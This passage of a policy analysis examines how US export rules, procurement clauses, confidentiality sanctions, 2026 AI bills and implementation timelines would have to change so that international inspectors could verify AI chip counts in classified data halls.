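The Commerce Department could create an export exception for the AI inspectorate, copied from the one for chemical weapons inspectors. It would cover what inspectors learn by looking at equipment and what the host tells them, as long as the facility agreement requires it. It would not cover chip designs, model weights or copies taken abroad. The State Department would need a parallel exemption in its arms regulations, because its current treaty exemption excludes Chinese inspectors.

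Many members of Congress would see this exception as helping Chinese intelligence just as they are trying to tighten export controls. That concern would be reasonable if the exception covered everything in the building. A narrow version would give a Chinese inspector less than the chemical exception can already give a Chinese national at an American chemical plant. The United States could also exclude job records and defense articles from the exception and rely on auditors for them, so the arms regulations might not need to change.

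### Notice in contracts, and penalties for leaks

The process in the DFARS clause on nuclear inspections begins only when a contractor reports that it has something to declare. A clause for AI should start the process earlier. Before installing more than, say, 1,000 AI chips for an agency, the provider would notify the program manager and the agency's treaty office. Within 60 days, the agency would write an access plan showing what an inspector could count, which covers the host would use and which racks would stay closed. The provider would keep delivery records and update the plan when it installed a new model of rack.

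Companies will object to paperwork for a treaty that may never exist, but the size threshold would exempt small contractors, and a provider needs most of these records anyway to know where its chips are. The plan would also cost much less to write while the hall is being designed than after the racks are running.

Confidentiality is harder to enforce, because international inspectors usually have immunity from prosecution. The chemical weapons law uses sanctions instead. If a court holds the United States liable for an inspector's actions, the inspector faces at least ten years of sanctions, including frozen assets. An inspector who willfully leaks American business secrets, causing losses for which the United States is held liable, is also barred from entering the United States. A country that knowingly encouraged an inspector to leak such secrets faces at least five years of sanctions,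 and its airlines lose landing rights.

These penalties protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, so they probably would not cover the most important leak from a classified hall, the Army's chip count. An AI statute should cover any information that the facility agreement marks as restricted. It should also make it a crime for US officials and American auditors to leak what they learn from other countries' halls, since China will want its own secrets protected.

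If sanctions on China were automatic, one careless inspector could end the agreement. The chemical law lets the President waive sanctions on a country if he certifies to Congress that national security requires it, and an AI law should do the same. No penalty will deter an intelligence service that has decided to spy, so the covers and fixed route have to prevent spying.

### Bills and policies in 2026

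The most ambitious proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause development of systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until the department had its staff and rules in place. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

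The bill's new department could supply the technical staff that an inspection program needs. The bill would also make it US policy to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. However, such a general policy would probably not authorize limits on the military under section 2573(b), and it would not let an inspector into a classified hall. Both versions of the bill are in committee, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them if they do not pass before the new Congress meets in January.

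Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is revising a second bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new models. Auditors who did that work would gain experience reading training records, and some could later get security clearances.

Members of both parties want to add chip export limits to the annual defense bill, and these could restrict inspections. Lau and colleagues describe one candidate, the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose latest version would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. If it passed, a Chinese inspector who reran part of a job through an account on an American system might break the law. The bill's drafters could add an exception for treaty inspections, or the agreement could have the operator do the rerun. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the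 new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks stricter controls would strengthen the US position in negotiations with China, which could help an agreement.

The White House currently opposes binding AI rules. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. The order may not legally prevent inspection of a hall, which is different from licensing a release, and a President can revoke it. Congress cannot negotiate a treaty for the President, but it could pass domestic rules over his veto, which Wiblin notes would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in several AI bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

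### How long the changes would take

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. Congress passed the implementing statute in October 1998, President Clinton signed the executive order in June 1999, and the Commerce Department published its rules for companies that December, almost seven years after signature. The nuclear protocol took more than ten years. The United States signed it in June 1998, and the statute followed in December 2006, the executive order in February 2008 and the Commerce rules in October 2008.

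Politics took up most of that time. Approval can be quick. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I on 26 May 1972, and it took effect on 3 October, three days after President Nixon signed the law approving it. But SALT I did not involve inspections of private companies. After Congress passed the two inspection statutes, the Commerce Department took another 14 months to issue the rules for chemicals and 22 months to issue those for nuclear sites.

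Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require a full register of chips within 120 days of taking effect. They also mention a staged alternative in which sites with more than 100,000 chips would have to be declared within ten days, which would cover the hypothetical campus and its 126,000 chips. If the United States moved at the pace it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would miss the 120-day deadline by about ten months. That convention took effect in April 1997, long before American companies had rules for admitting inspectors. For the nuclear protocol, the government waited until its rules were ready and brought the protocol into force in 2009. It should do the same for an AI agreement, and draft the regulations while Congress is still debating the statute.

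The steps below run from the slowest to the fastest. Where no precedent appears, the time is an estimate.

| Step | Time to allow | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the agreement and pass the statute | Four months to more than eight years | SALT I and the nuclear protocol |
| Add a procurement clause | Up to several years | The Pentagon's foreign-influence rule began as a 2021 case and was still only a proposal in mid-2026 |
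| Write the rules for companies | 14 to 22 months after the statute | The chemical and nuclear rules |
| Build and accredit a separate Top Secret hall | 12 to 18 months for accreditation, plus construction | Recent accreditation times |
| Amend the NISPOM | Eight months after publication, plus drafting | The 2020 rule, which gave contractors until August 2021 to carry out most of it |
| Change disclosure policy and intelligence directives | Several months | None |
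| Modify cloud contracts | One to six months | None |
| Add an export exception | Weeks, if Commerce uses an interim rule | The 16 November rule on overseas data centers took this form |
| Sign an executive order | Days, once the agencies agree | The chemical and nuclear orders came 8 and 14 months after their statutes, so agreement can be slow |

### Preparations that need no agreement

Section 2574(b) of the U.S. Code already lets the Secretary of State plan and prepare inspection systems that "may become part of" US arms control, and plan how to fund them. Putting a system into effect needs separate legal authority, but the State Department could draft the statute, the regulations and a model facility agreement now.

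Agencies could also change their classification guides, which contractors use to determine what information about a subject is classified. For the Secret hall, the Army could write: "The total number of commercial AI chips in this hall is unclassified. The number becomes Secret when combined with the customer's name, hourly power use or planned purchases." An official with classification authority would have to agree that the number alone does no identifiable damage to national security. The provider still could not give an unpublished number to a foreigner, but the Army could later release it without a declassification review.

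Preparing for inspections costs least in new buildings. An agency ordering a classified hall can give the hall its own site and power supply, with a meter outside the secure area. It can ask for racks whose trays an inspector could count through a cover, and for a lockable room near the entrance for inspectors' equipment. The contract can include a priced option for inspections, so that the provider has already agreed to the terms if the government ever needs them. Operators of existing halls can at least start keeping complete records of chip deliveries, removals and repairs.

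The Army could then test the arrangements by having Americans with security clearances act as the inspectors. They would get the same covers, sheets and time limits as a foreign team and try to learn as much as they could. If they left knowing only the chip count, the Army would have good evidence for a disclosure decision. If they also worked out the customer's name, the Army could redesign the covers before any foreign inspector arrived.
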